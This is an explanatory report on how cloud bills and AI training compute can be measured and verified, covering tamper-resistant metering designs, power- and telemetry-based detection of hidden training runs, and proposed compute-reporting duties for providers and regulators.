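The research papers show that a provider could overcharge in ways customers would struggle to detect, but not that any named provider does. The closest evidence of actual overcharging comes from Vaudit, a startup that audits AI bills. It reviewed $34 million of invoices from 60 companies between March and June 2026 and reported $1.7 million in overcharges, or 5%, according to Business Today's *Anthropic, OpenAI customers overbilled by $1.7 million due to billing errors*. Most of the problems involved Anthropic's Claude Code. Anthropic and OpenAI said they had seen no evidence of billing errors. Vaudit has a commercial interest in finding errors, but it says providers refunded about 80% of the charges its customers disputed. One suggested cause is agents that kept retrying a failed task, in which case the token counts could have been correct.

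The errors that companies have admitted look like accidents. In July 2026, Anthropic sent a South Korean user an invoice for $16.6 million because of a faulty automatic-payment setting, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Acknowledges $16.6 Million Billing Error*. The bank declined the charge and the user owed nothing. In November, OpenAI admitted that it had undercounted subscribers' GPT-6.2 usage. After the correction, they reached their limits up to 40% faster, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over*.

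A correct bill can also be unexpectedly high. Albergotti (2026), in *AI makes mistakes, too*, describes an OpenAI agent that got stuck reviewing the same data while its owner was travelling and ran up almost $500 in charges, which OpenAI did not refund. Albergotti had never set a limit on automatic top-ups and now advises others to set one.

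## Meters that both tenant and provider can trust

A tenant that rents whole servers can measure much more than a customer who buys tokens, but nobody else has to believe its measurements. Suppose the tenant's log shows servers down for 3% of the example run, while the provider's history shows them running throughout. The tenant could have deleted heartbeats to claim a refund, or the provider could have changed its history to avoid paying one. Comparing the two records reveals the disagreement but can't settle it, because each side wrote its own.

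For more than a decade, researchers have designed meters that neither the tenant nor the provider can alter alone. The designs differ in where the meter sits and in what both sides then have to trust.

### A monitor beneath the hypervisor

ALIBI, a system from 2013, puts the meter underneath the provider's own software by using nested virtualization, in which one hypervisor runs inside another. A trusted monitor runs at the bottom, the provider's hypervisor runs on top of it, and the customers' virtual machines run on top of that. The monitor measures how much memory and processor time each virtual machine receives and reports the amounts to the customer. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip in the server, records a hash of the software the server starts and signs the hash, so the customer can check that the monitor is the agreed one.

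The tenant and provider both have to trust everything in the bottom layer, so it should be small enough to inspect. Tople and colleagues, whose own meter is VeriCount, object that ALIBI's bottom layer contains the whole Linux kernel and its built-in hypervisor. Such software runs to millions of lines.

Their other objection is that any meter that monitors a program from outside can correctly measure how much the program used, but can't determine whether the customer asked for the work. If a customer orders one run of a one-hour program and the provider's operating system starts two, the meter accurately reports two hours. Tople and colleagues list four such ways to inflate a bill, and VeriCount has a defence against each.

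| What the provider's system does | How VeriCount exposes it |
|---|---|
| Starts extra copies of the program | Each copy registers its own identifier, and the customer sees an unfamiliar one on the bill |
| Feeds the program the same input again | Every input must carry a secret random number, which only the customer can advance |
| Crashes the program and restarts it | A hardware counter goes up with each restart, and the bill includes the count |
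| Answers the program's requests slowly | The meter times each wait and compares it with an agreed limit |

### A program that counts its own use

VeriCount, first presented in 2018, has each program meter itself. The program runs in an enclave, a region of memory that Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) shield from all other software on the machine, including the operating system. The metering code sits in the same enclave, so it runs whenever the program does. The procedure has five steps:

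1. The customer and the provider agree on a price for each resource, how many times the provider may restart a crashed program, and how long the operating system may take to answer a request.
2. The customer compiles the program with a tool that inserts calls to the metering code. The tool also blocks the program from the meter's part of the memory, because a dishonest customer might otherwise edit the count.
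3. The provider runs a checker on the compiled program and refuses it if the calls or the block are missing.
4. While the program runs, the meter notes the time whenever the program enters or leaves the enclave, and adds up the bytes it reads, writes and sends.
5. At the end, an analyser in an enclave recalculates the charge, compares it with the provider's bill, and signs the result along with any discrepancies.

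VeriCount adds 542 lines of code that the tenant and the provider must both trust: 230 for the meter, 180 for the checker and 132 for the analyser. They must also trust the processor and about 80,000 lines of Intel's SGX libraries.

In Tople and colleagues' tests on a laptop with SGX enabled, metered programs took 3.62% longer on average than the same programs running unmetered in an enclave. That figure excludes the overhead of moving a program into an enclave, which can be large. In a simulation of SGX, where programs run much faster, metering slowed them by 16.03%.

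VeriCount's counts of data agreed closely with those of other tools, differing by 0.66% on average for network traffic. Its clock, however, counts only whole seconds, so it recorded zero for a program that the operating system timed at 0.91 seconds. For a web server, the operating system recorded 16.12 seconds of processor time, while VeriCount recorded 5 seconds inside the enclave and 13 outside it, mostly spent waiting for requests. Both measurements were correct, but a customer who pays only for time inside the enclave would owe less than a third as much as one billed by the operating system's figure, so the agreement has to specify which time is billed.

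### A timer that can only understate

*S-FaaS* (Alder, Asokan and colleagues, 2018) argues that a hostile provider could still inflate the time VeriCount measures. VeriCount requests the time from a service outside the enclave through the operating system, which can hold back the answer. The operating system can also interrupt the program when the program hasn't requested anything. VeriCount doesn't detect these pauses, so it counts them as work. If a function needs two seconds and the operating system suspends it for eight, VeriCount can report ten.

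S-FaaS meters function-as-a-service, in which customers upload small functions and pay for each run, which often lasts less than a second. It uses the two threads that many Intel processor cores can run at once. One thread runs the customer's function, and the other repeats a loop that takes a fixed number of processor cycles, counting each pass as one tick.

The timer must detect when the function has stopped. Before each loop, it reads the memory location where the processor would save the function's state during an interruption. It then runs the loop as a transaction, a group of operations that the processor either completes or cancels as a whole. If the operating system interrupts the function, the processor writes to that location, which cancels the transaction, and the tick isn't counted. When the function resumes, a short routine restores the timer's marker and counting continues.

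With ticks of a million cycles on a 3-gigahertz processor, a two-second function takes 6,000 ticks. If the provider suspends it for eight seconds, the count is still at most 6,000, and usually a tick or so lower. Interrupting the timer also only loses ticks. The provider can lower the count but not inflate it, so it has no reason to interfere. When the function finishes, the enclave signs the number of ticks, their length and the memory used. The function can add a tag that links the measurement to a genuine request, to guard against the provider running the function when nobody requested it.

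The timer loses more time at each interruption when its ticks are long, and it loses time to the checks between loops when they are very short. At 630 cycles per tick, it visibly undercounted.

Metering made test functions 5.3% to 6.3% slower than in an unmetered enclave. The higher figure includes encrypting the data and signing a receipt for the customer. S-FaaS also takes up the core's second thread for each running function. The tests ran on an otherwise idle machine, where occupying that thread had little effect, so performance might suffer more in a busy data centre. Alder and colleagues say that some cloud providers already switch off second threads for other reasons. Their metering code is about 731 lines long, but it relies on a 65,000-line JavaScript interpreter to keep the customer's function away from the timer.

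A lower bound is useful in a billing dispute, because the customer can be sure that the function ran for at least the time charged. It would be much less useful for enforcing a limit on computing, because a developer could lower the figure by interrupting the timer.

### A notary for the bill

A neutral third party can also hold the records. Park, Han and colleagues (2013) built such a system, described in *THEMIS*, and ran it on a cloud service called iCubeCloud. The third party, which they call a cloud notary authority, produces evidence for each billing transaction that both the customer and the provider can verify. Neither can later alter the record or deny having agreed to it. A separate monitor, which relies on a TPM, checks whether the provider is meeting its service-level agreement.

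A THEMIS transaction took 4.89 milliseconds on average, compared with 82.51 for one that used ordinary digital signatures. The difference matters for services that bill millions of tiny transactions but hardly at all for a GPU cluster. If the example tenant recorded one transaction for each of its 184,320 server-hours, the month's processing would take about 15 minutes with THEMIS and about four hours with ordinary signatures.

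The notary would help with the missing 3%. If the tenant and the provider had to confirm each server's state every hour, a dispute over an outage would come up the same day, while engineers could still examine the server. But a notary can only preserve what the two sides agreed to, so it wouldn't catch the error if both relied on a faulty reading.

### Metering the GPU itself

These designs measure ordinary servers. An SGX enclave covers only code on the server's main processor, so VeriCount would time the part of a training program that hands work to the GPUs and miss nearly all the arithmetic. Processors of that period set aside at most 128 megabytes of memory for enclaves, while an H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes.

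*Agora*, the proposal to charge customers for the parts of a GPU they use, reads the GPU's own counters about ten times a second. It records how busy the matrix-multiplication circuits were, how much of the memory bandwidth the job used, and how much traffic crossed the links between GPUs. The charge for a rental is then:

charge = sum over time of (a + b₁u₁ + b₂u₂ + b₃u₃)

Here a is a fixed charge for holding the server, u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the three readings as shares of their maximum, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ are their prices. The fixed charge is a quarter of the normal hourly price. *Agora* sets the other prices so that a customer with average use of all three resources pays another quarter of the normal price for each. On a $20 server, a customer who uses twice the average amount of matrix multiplication, an average amount of memory bandwidth and half the average link traffic pays the $5 fixed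 charge plus $10, $5 and $2.50, or $22.50 an hour. A cap limits the charge to one and a half times the normal price, or $30.

The provider keeps the readings and gives them to the tenant with the bill. A tenant with access to the counters can compare these readings with its own, even if they were taken at different times. The GPU averages its activity over each interval, so readings taken once a second should add up to the same total as readings taken ten times a second. At *Agora*'s eight bytes a reading, the provider's record for the example cluster would be about 425 gigabytes.

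*Agora* acknowledges that a provider could still fabricate the record. Charging by use gives the provider more reason to do so than charging by the hour. If a provider overstated matrix multiplication by 10%, a customer with average use would pay an extra $0.50 per server-hour, or about $92,000 over the example rental.

*Agora* leaves one remedy, a tamper-evident log, to future work. The provider would regularly commit to a hash of all the readings so far, and any later change to them would alter the hash. That would stop a provider from rewriting last week's readings after a complaint, but not from recording a false reading in the first place, so the tenant would still need its own counters or a protected meter.

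Another approach ties the bill to evidence that the computation took place. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) proposes this for hosted models. Its design links each request to the model's execution, the metered usage and the charge, and the audit matches accepted requests to receipts one by one. The paper also describes an earlier system, VeriML, which checks a random sample of training steps to support fair payment. The sample can be small. If a provider skipped 1% of the example run's 500,000 steps, checking 300 steps at random would catch at least one missing step about 95% of the time.

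### Receipts that follow the computation

A tenant that wants to prove how much computation went into a model needs a count that stays attached to the model's parameters. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor. This processor would monitor the data and instructions going in and out of the chip, count the chip's operations, and send a signed receipt with each intermediate result.

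Receipts could be combined. If three chips contributed X, Y and Z FLOP to a result, a new receipt could show the total, X + Y + Z, or only that the total was less than some larger amount. The example tenant could prove that its model took less than 10²⁵ FLOP without disclosing the model's size or the exact total.

Adding the chips' counts together can include the same operations twice, because chips send results back and forth. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result and count to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back with a count of 3,000. If A adds that to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000 operations. In training, two chips that swapped results after every step and added each other's totals would roughly double the count each time.

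Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, avoid this by keeping a separate count for every chip:

1. Each chip restarts to clear its memory. Its guarantee processor creates a new session number and sets the count to zero.
2. The processor keeps a list of every chip whose work could have influenced its data, with a count for each.
3. When a chip sends data, its processor sends the whole list ahead of the data.
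4. The receiving processor adds any chips missing from its own list. Where both lists include the same chip, it keeps the higher count.

In the example with two chips, A's list now shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which add up to the correct total of 3,000 however many times the chips exchange data. The list would take about 30 megabytes for a million chips and about 60 kilobytes for the example's 2,048 chips.

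The total can still be wrong. For example, a developer could train a model, save the result and bring it back into the cluster disguised as ordinary training data, so that the count omits the earlier training. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor inspect outside data and sign its hash. Another option is to delay the use of outside data. If the hardware allowed 10²⁶ FLOP per run and required a three-month wait before a new run could use outside data, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP this way.

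The total would also follow different rules from the legal ones. The guarantee processor would count every operation the chip executed, including the recalculation that the European Commission lets developers leave out. But Petrie and Aarne note that it could miss work on results that a chip never sends, such as failed attempts at generating synthetic data, which the Commission counts if the data is private.

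In 2025 this system was a design, and most of its parts had not been built. Petrie and Aarne estimated that a working version would cost $10 million to $100 million. Adapting existing seals and other tamper-detection methods to AI chips would take 2 to 10 person-years, and designing an open-source guarantee processor would take 10 to 40. The software that would record the chips' operations and check them automatically still needed significant research.

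They considered the network card the most promising place for other companies to add the processor, because those companies could fit it to existing servers. Petrie and colleagues expect that early versions might use one card for a whole server or a small group of servers. Building the processor into the chips themselves would be more secure but much slower. Petrie and Aarne estimated that, from when the manufacturer started work, chips with the feature would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones at the frontier of AI development.

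### When the protected hardware fails

Most of these meters depend on keeping a secret in the hardware hidden from the provider, which owns the machine. The provider can run any software on its servers and has unsupervised access to them for as long as it wants. It can use side channels, which reveal secrets through effects such as timing or patterns of memory use, or physically interfere with the hardware. Petrie and Aarne describe attackers who replace a device's firmware and then disturb its voltage as it checks the firmware's signature, so that the check passes.

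People usually worry about such attacks because they can expose a customer's data. They can also leak the meter's own secrets, which would let the provider invent usage.

| Design | What it relies on | What a provider could do if that failed |
|---|---|---|
| ALIBI | The TPM's signed record of which software started | Run an altered monitor and present it as the genuine one |
| VeriCount | Secret identifiers and random numbers in the enclave | Rerun the customer's inputs and bill for the repeats |
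| S-FaaS | A signing key that many enclaves can share | Sign any usage figure |
| Hardware receipts | Encryption keys in each guarantee processor | Send false counts in the name of other chips |

Tople and colleagues exclude side channels from their analysis. Alder and colleagues treat defences against them as a separate problem, but acknowledge that other researchers had already shown several side-channel attacks on SGX. S-FaaS can limit the damage by giving each large customer its own version of the enclave, so that breaking one doesn't expose the keys for the rest.

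Researchers keep finding weaknesses in newer hardware. In October 2025, Intel published a security notice about an attack called TEE.fail, which *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites in discussing how to show that protected virtual machines run in a data centre. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new firmware, so a customer should check that a signed report comes from a patched version. An attacker who has already copied a key can still use it until the manufacturer revokes it.

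A provider's incentive to break the meter depends on what it would gain and what it would risk. A large cloud company that inflated the example bill by 1% would risk contracts worth far more than the extra $37,000, and it would need the cooperation of several employees to extract keys from its own servers. An anonymous host on a marketplace has less to lose. Alder and colleagues similarly note that small providers have no reputation for customers to rely on. The customers who most need a trusted meter may therefore be renting from the hosts with the most reason to break it.

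A tenant should keep its own log even when it has a signed meter. If the meter shows a full day of use for a server that sent no heartbeats, at least one of the two records is wrong, and a valid signature doesn't show which.

### What a tenant can get in 2026

It is unclear whether any large provider offers such a meter in 2026. *Agora* surveyed ten providers, including four traditional cloud companies, and several already charged separately for GPU, processor and memory use by the second. But the survey covered pricing and did not examine whether customers could verify the readings. The billing documents from AWS and CoreWeave don't describe such a meter, and an H100's attestation doesn't record usage. A provider could still offer a verifiable meter in a private contract.

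Alpay and Alpay note that many tenants rent GPUs that offer them no attestation, so those tenants couldn't use a meter based on the GPU's signature. Monfared and colleagues built timing probes that need no trusted hardware, but the probes don't produce a total for the bill.

The closest commercial work that Petrie and Aarne identified in 2025 came from Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, which were developing software that runs in a trusted execution environment on the server's main processor and produces a credible record of how a developer trained a model. Such software needs no new chips, but it relies on existing hardware protections and on the GPU reporting its work correctly to the server.

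Providers may also see little benefit in building a better meter. *Agora* simulated a switch from hourly prices to its own system. When the only new customers were those the hourly price had excluded, the provider's revenue fell by 1.8% in the median case and rose in only 32% of cases. Tenants that buy large clusters for training are the least likely to push for the change, because they usually negotiate their prices instead of paying by the meter.

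A tenant can get part of the benefit through its contract, without special hardware. Each day, the tenant and the provider could exchange signed, timestamped hashes of their logs of when each server started, stopped or failed. Either side could still write a false entry on the day, but neither could change its log later without the other being able to detect it. If the provider claimed on the thirtieth that a server had been running on the third, the tenant could ask for the provider's log from the third and check it against that day's hash.

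## Using metered compute to check compliance with rules on AI training

A regulator enforcing a limit on training compute can't rely on the tenant and the provider to check each other's figures as they do for billing. The tenant may benefit from a low figure, and the provider charges the same hourly rate no matter how many operations the GPUs perform. The regulator also needs the total FLOP used to train a model, not the hours billed, and the training may have been spread across several clouds.

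The developer, the provider and instruments that neither of them controls can each supply part of the answer.

| Source | What it shows best | What the regulator has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's report | Which model the work went into, and how many operations it needed | The developer's logs |
| The provider's records | Which chips a customer had, and for how long | The provider's logs, and that no other provider is missing |
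| Independent measurement | Whether a site was training, and how much energy it used | The instruments and their calibration |

### Checking a developer's report against its bills

The EU and the US states with compute thresholds rely on developers to estimate their own training compute. An outsider would find it very hard to reconstruct the total, but a regulator with the developer's cloud bills can check whether the estimate is plausible.

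The example run's bill covers 1,474,560 H100-hours, enough for at most 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 16-bit precision. The developer's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP implies that the GPUs ran at 40% of their peak, which is normal. An estimate of 5 × 10²³ would imply less than 10%, and the regulator would want to know why the developer paid $3.7 million for GPUs and used so little of their capacity. But an estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁴ would imply 29%, which a badly tuned job might reach, so the regulator couldn't detect an understatement of that size from the bill.

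Bills are better evidence that a developer stayed below a threshold than that it crossed one. An H100 running continuously at its 8-bit peak would need about 14 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations. A developer with fewer H100-hours than that can't have reached California's threshold, whatever its utilization. At $2.50 an hour, that many hours would cost $35 million, so most tenants could use their invoices to show that they stayed below the threshold. For the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, the cut-off is about 1.4 million hours. The example run is just above it, so its developer would also have to show which number format it used. In every case, the regulator has to be sure it has seen all the bills.

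### Cloud companies as intermediaries

The regulator could get the records straight from the cloud companies. Heim and colleagues proposed this in 2024, pointing out that governments already use private companies in this way. Airlines check passengers' identities, keep records and refuse boarding to people who break the rules, and banks do much the same to stop money laundering. Heim and colleagues give cloud providers four roles:

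- Securers protect customers' models and data from theft.
- Record keepers store basic information about who used how much compute.
- Verifiers check customers' identities and whether their activities match the rules.
- Enforcers restrict the access of customers who don't comply.

Providers already collect much of the necessary data to bill customers. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably use it to work out whether a job is training a large model and how much compute it has consumed. Providers couldn't tell what data the model trained on, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. The duties would fall only on providers that can support frontier AI, the few customers who work at that scale, and companies that train in their own data centres.

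US Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. It also sought to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

### An audit of what providers supplied

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* turns the record-keeping role into a procedure that could start within about a year. The audit would support the possible American cap on foreign providers' sales of computing. It has four steps:

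1. The provider collects its cluster allocation logs and billing records for the period and links them to each customer. It adds readings of utilization or power where it has them.
2. It calculates each customer's compute with the hardware formula (peak rate × utilization × time × chips).
3. It adds up each customer's jobs and compares the result with the GPU-hours it billed.
4. Twice a year, it sends the totals and supporting records to an accredited auditor or to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency in the US Department of Commerce that enforces export controls.

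A provider that can't measure utilization may apply a default figure to the billed GPU-hours or estimate the compute from power use. The choice of default could decide whether a customer is found to comply. Suppose a rule allowed each customer 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP per half-year. The example tenant, at its measured utilization of 40%, used 2.1 × 10²⁴, within the limit. With a default of 50%, the provider would report 2.6 × 10²⁴, a violation. With a default of 30%, it would report 1.6 × 10²⁴, even for a customer that had used 2.6 × 10²⁴ in the same GPU-hours. A high default makes the regulator less likely to miss a violation, and it gives customers a reason to share their own measurements.

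The comparison in the third step would catch arithmetic mistakes and forgotten jobs, but not a provider that left a customer out of both sets of records, because the provider keeps both sets.

The paper rates the audit's effectiveness as "medium", meaning it offers meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor could get around it. The rating is the researchers' judgement, and they have not tested the audit. Because customers can split a run across several providers, the paper suggests that providers share data, as American banks do to detect fraud.

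BIS also has no system yet for accrediting auditors, and it lacks the money to do all the checking itself. To keep the work manageable, the paper suggests auditing only customers in high-risk countries who use more than a set number of GPU-hours per quarter.

### The law on remote access

American export controls cover the sale of advanced chips, but as of July 2026 they did not directly regulate renting time on those chips through the cloud. BIS could still regulate it indirectly, by attaching conditions to the licences under which foreign providers buy chips. It has also said that Americans may need a licence to help train AI models for organizations headquartered in countries under an American arms embargo, if they know that the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

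Members of both houses of Congress have introduced the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to advanced computing that puts national security or foreign policy at risk. Congress was still considering it in July 2026. The Chip Security Act, which passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. This would show where a chip is, but not who is renting it or for what.

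### Estimating operations from electricity

A regulator that trusts neither company's records could measure the electricity. Every operation uses energy, so a power meter should give some indication of how much computation took place. The simplest estimate subtracts the energy that went to other things and divides the rest by the cost of one operation:

FLOP ≈ (energy above idle − energy for moving data − overhead power × time) ÷ energy per operation

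The constants come from calibration runs with a known number of operations. One researcher tried this in 2026 on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small single-board NVIDIA computer, using its power and memory readings. Across 21 small training set-ups, the estimates were off by 4.5% on average.

The researcher then moved to two V100s, data-centre GPUs that are several generations old, and added the traffic on the link between them as a third reading. The researcher calibrated the formula on two-thirds of 88 training set-ups and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 200 random splits. The median error was 15.1% with all three readings and 12.9% with power alone, so the extra readings made the estimate worse. Replacing the formula with a small neural network reduced the error to 10.4%.

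Disguising the runs raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. An error of 41% would make a run of 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP look like one of 10²⁵. The same person designed both the estimator and the disguises, so a determined developer might hide a run more effectively. The tests also used short runs on random tokens and relied on the machines' own sensors, which a dishonest operator could tamper with.

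A meter on the power cable would be much harder to tamper with, but the energy used per operation would still be uncertain, because it depends on the number format, the data and the clock speed, which the meter doesn't record. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per 16-bit operation on an A100. One job could therefore perform about twice as many operations as another while using the same amount of electricity.

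Kimpson and colleagues used this range to calculate how much undeclared work even a perfectly accurate meter could not rule out. If the regulator knows only the power draw and the number format of the declared job, that amount is up to 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity for the period. (The figure can exceed 1 because the chip performs some other operations faster.) This is a worst case that may be impossible to reach, but in a test on real hardware the researchers hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity.

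The limit falls as the regulator learns more. The last column applies the A100 results to the example cluster of H100s, so it gives only a rough idea of scale.

| What the regulator knows, cumulatively | Most work that could stay hidden, as a share of capacity | In the example run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power draw and the declared number format | 1.16 | 6.1 × 10²⁴ |
| What the declared job costs in energy, from running it again on trusted hardware | 0.34 | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
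| That any hidden work resembles one of two tested language-model set-ups | 0.071 | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| How much power the chip uses for everything except calculation while it is busy | 0.059 | 3.1 × 10²³ |

Even the limit in the last row would be high enough to train a model above the EU's lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP. Every row after the first also assumes that the regulator can see the chip's clock speed, which nobody can yet do independently. Without the clock speed, rerunning the declared job barely lowers the limit, which stays at about the chip's whole capacity. Power readings alone are therefore a weak check on how much computation took place.

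### Recognizing a training run

A regulator may first need to know whether a site is training models, for example if its operator has declared that the site only runs inference (answering users' questions). Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, so the two use power differently.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to distinguish AI training from other GPU work using nine standard GPU readings, taken once a second. The readings include power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, and reveal nothing directly about the model's code or data. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference, and other work such as cryptocurrency mining and video processing on nine types of NVIDIA GPU. They then trained a classifier that combines the outputs of 400 decision trees.

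The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. Over five rounds, the researchers disguised training in new ways and retrained the classifier on the results. It detected 43–87% of training hidden by the hardest disguises when it had not seen that kind of disguise before. It detected at least 99.6% of training jobs that used several GPUs, even when they were disguised. This result matters more for regulation because large models need many GPUs.

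The classifier also labelled 3.06% of the other work as training. At that rate, a provider that screened 1,000 non-training jobs would wrongly flag about 31 of them. The threshold is adjustable, so a provider could set it to reduce false alarms, or a regulator could set it to miss fewer training runs.

If the suspect rents hardware from a cloud company, the company can often take these readings itself. If the suspect owns the hardware, the regulator needs chips that sign the readings and protect them from tampering, and monitoring software that the owner can't replace. According to Kimpson and colleagues, such protections do not yet exist.

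*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a power meter on the supply to a whole facility, outside the operator's control. A large synchronous training run makes the facility's power use rise and fall with every step. Inference serves many unrelated requests, so its power use has no such regular pattern.

The rhythm drifts when a GPU overheats or a network link slows down, which defeats a test that looks for one fixed frequency. In simulations, such a test detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% once the rhythm drifted moderately. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a better method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. It has three stages:

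1. It cuts a five-minute recording into overlapping pieces of 16 seconds and measures how strong each frequency is in each piece.
2. It looks for the path through the pieces that follows the strongest frequencies, with a penalty for every jump from one frequency to another.
3. It reports training if the best path scores higher than almost any path in recordings without a large training run.

The method detected at least 96% of simulated training runs when its threshold was set to give false alarms on 1% of recordings without a training run. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32%.

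Disguising the training again reduced accuracy, and the strongest disguise hid it in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings. But the regulator can keep watching, and a full day of recordings was still enough to detect at least 87% of the disguised runs. Over that day, the method wrongly flagged about one innocent site in a thousand. In tests with a small language model, the most effective disguises also needed 93–267% more compute to train the model equally well. If the same held for the example run, even the cheapest of these disguises would add about $3.4 million to a bill of $3.7 million.

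These results are promising, but they come from simulated power data because Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real multi-GPU facility. Their simulated training steps took about 0.7 to 2 seconds. The example run's steps take 4.92 seconds, so a regulator would have to search for slower rhythms, which requires longer segments of the recording. Legitimate work, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight, can also have a regular rhythm. A detection shows only that a site is probably training a model, not how large the model is.

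### Making the declared work add up

In compute accounting, as Baker and colleagues describe it, the operator declares everything its cluster did, and the declared work has to add up to the total expected of the cluster. If it does, the cluster had no capacity left for a secret training run, so the regulator doesn't need to be able to recognize one.

This works only if the declarations are true, since an invented job could account for the same compute. Baker and colleagues therefore pair it with checks on the declared work, such as rerunning part of it to see if the result matches.

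A tenant's ledger could serve as the declaration, because it already assigns every billed GPU-hour to a class. The provider's records supply the total, and other evidence can support each class:

| Class in the ledger | GPU-hours | Evidence the regulator could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable | 44,237 | The provider's fault history |
| Idle | 44,237 | Low power readings for the same minutes |
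| Spent on work later redone | 29,491 | The training log and the checkpoint the job returned to |
| Productive | 1,356,595 | Saved checkpoints, with some steps run again as a sample |
| Total | 1,474,560 | The provider's allocation records |

Idle hours are fairly easy to check because a GPU draws much less power when idle. In their paper on detecting training, Kimpson and colleagues measured an idle A100 drawing 63–96 watts and report that a fully busy one draws about 370 watts.

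The productive hours are harder to check. They make up all the remaining time, but the GPUs ran at only 43.5% of their peak during them. If the regulator's engineers believe that a job like this should reach 50%, the shortfall is 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or 15% of the declared training compute. The cause could be a slow network or an undeclared job. The tenant can make the innocent explanation more credible with its step times and acceptance-test benchmarks. Until researchers can predict how fast a given job should run on a given cluster, regulators will have to tolerate gaps of about this size.

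In a data centre with many customers, the provider also has to account for the capacity each customer rented and the capacity nobody rented. Baker and colleagues limit their proposal to thousands of chips running for several months, so the example run of 2,048 GPUs for one month might be too small. They also point out that a small undeclared job and a small false declaration could together amount to a large violation, so they suggest setting the threshold for each check at, for instance, half the overall limit.

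Compute accounting can't detect a data centre that nobody has declared. To find one, governments would have to rely on chip registries, inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Inspections can fail. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China and of using fake servers with copied serial-number stickers to convince inspectors that the real ones were still in place.

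### What the ledger would give away

A ledger reveals a lot about a developer's business. It shows when a training run began and ended, which hints at when the product will launch. It shows how large a cluster the company can afford and how well its engineers use it. Anyone who knows the training compute and the number of tokens can also work out the model's size with the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D:

P ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ ÷ (6 × 5 × 10¹²) = 70 billion parameters

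Full verification would expose even more, because the declarations Baker and colleagues describe would include the model's parameters, training data and code, which are an AI company's most valuable secrets. They consider information about who owns which chips much less sensitive.

One proposal is to examine the secret material on a computer cluster whose security both sides have checked, so that only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail", leaves it. The signed FLOP receipts that researchers have proposed for future chips would also keep a model's size private. With existing hardware, a developer could report only its total FLOP and the hash of its ledger, and hand over the ledger if the regulator had doubts. But a regulator has to take more on trust when a developer discloses less.

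### Arguments for and against reporting duties

Supporters of these duties argue that developers' own reports are too weak to rely on, and that verification could lead to more cooperation. Baker and colleagues expect countries to be unwilling to limit their AI development if they can't check that their rivals are doing the same. Better checks could also replace cruder policies such as American export controls, which currently block harmless uses of AI chips along with military ones. A reliable way of seeing how customers use the chips might allow more sales.

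A reporting duty could also help decide who is to blame for a violation. A provider that reports a suspicious customer is probably not an accomplice, while failing to report one would be evidence against it. But this would give providers a reason to report every doubtful case, which would burden innocent customers too.

The main objections concern privacy, competition and power. Heim and colleagues warn that oversight could make American providers less attractive abroad, particularly to foreign governments, and that AI companies might move to countries with weaker rules. They therefore see international adoption as essential. Baker and colleagues add that verification could leak secrets, slow innovation and concentrate information in a few hands.

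Compute is an imperfect measure of danger. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that some of the most worrying uses, such as developing weapons of mass destruction, may not need exceptional amounts of it. As chips and algorithms improve, developers can also reach the same capabilities with less hardware. Baker and colleagues conclude that compute limits can't prevent violations indefinitely, but can give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

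These objections are weaker against some duties than others. Providers already hold allocation and billing records. These reveal little about a model and set a firm upper limit on the compute a customer could have used. Requiring providers to keep them for their largest customers would cost little. Continuous GPU readings and power monitoring are more intrusive, and the evidence for them comes from small experiments and simulations. Regulators would need trials in working data centres before they could justify making either compulsory.
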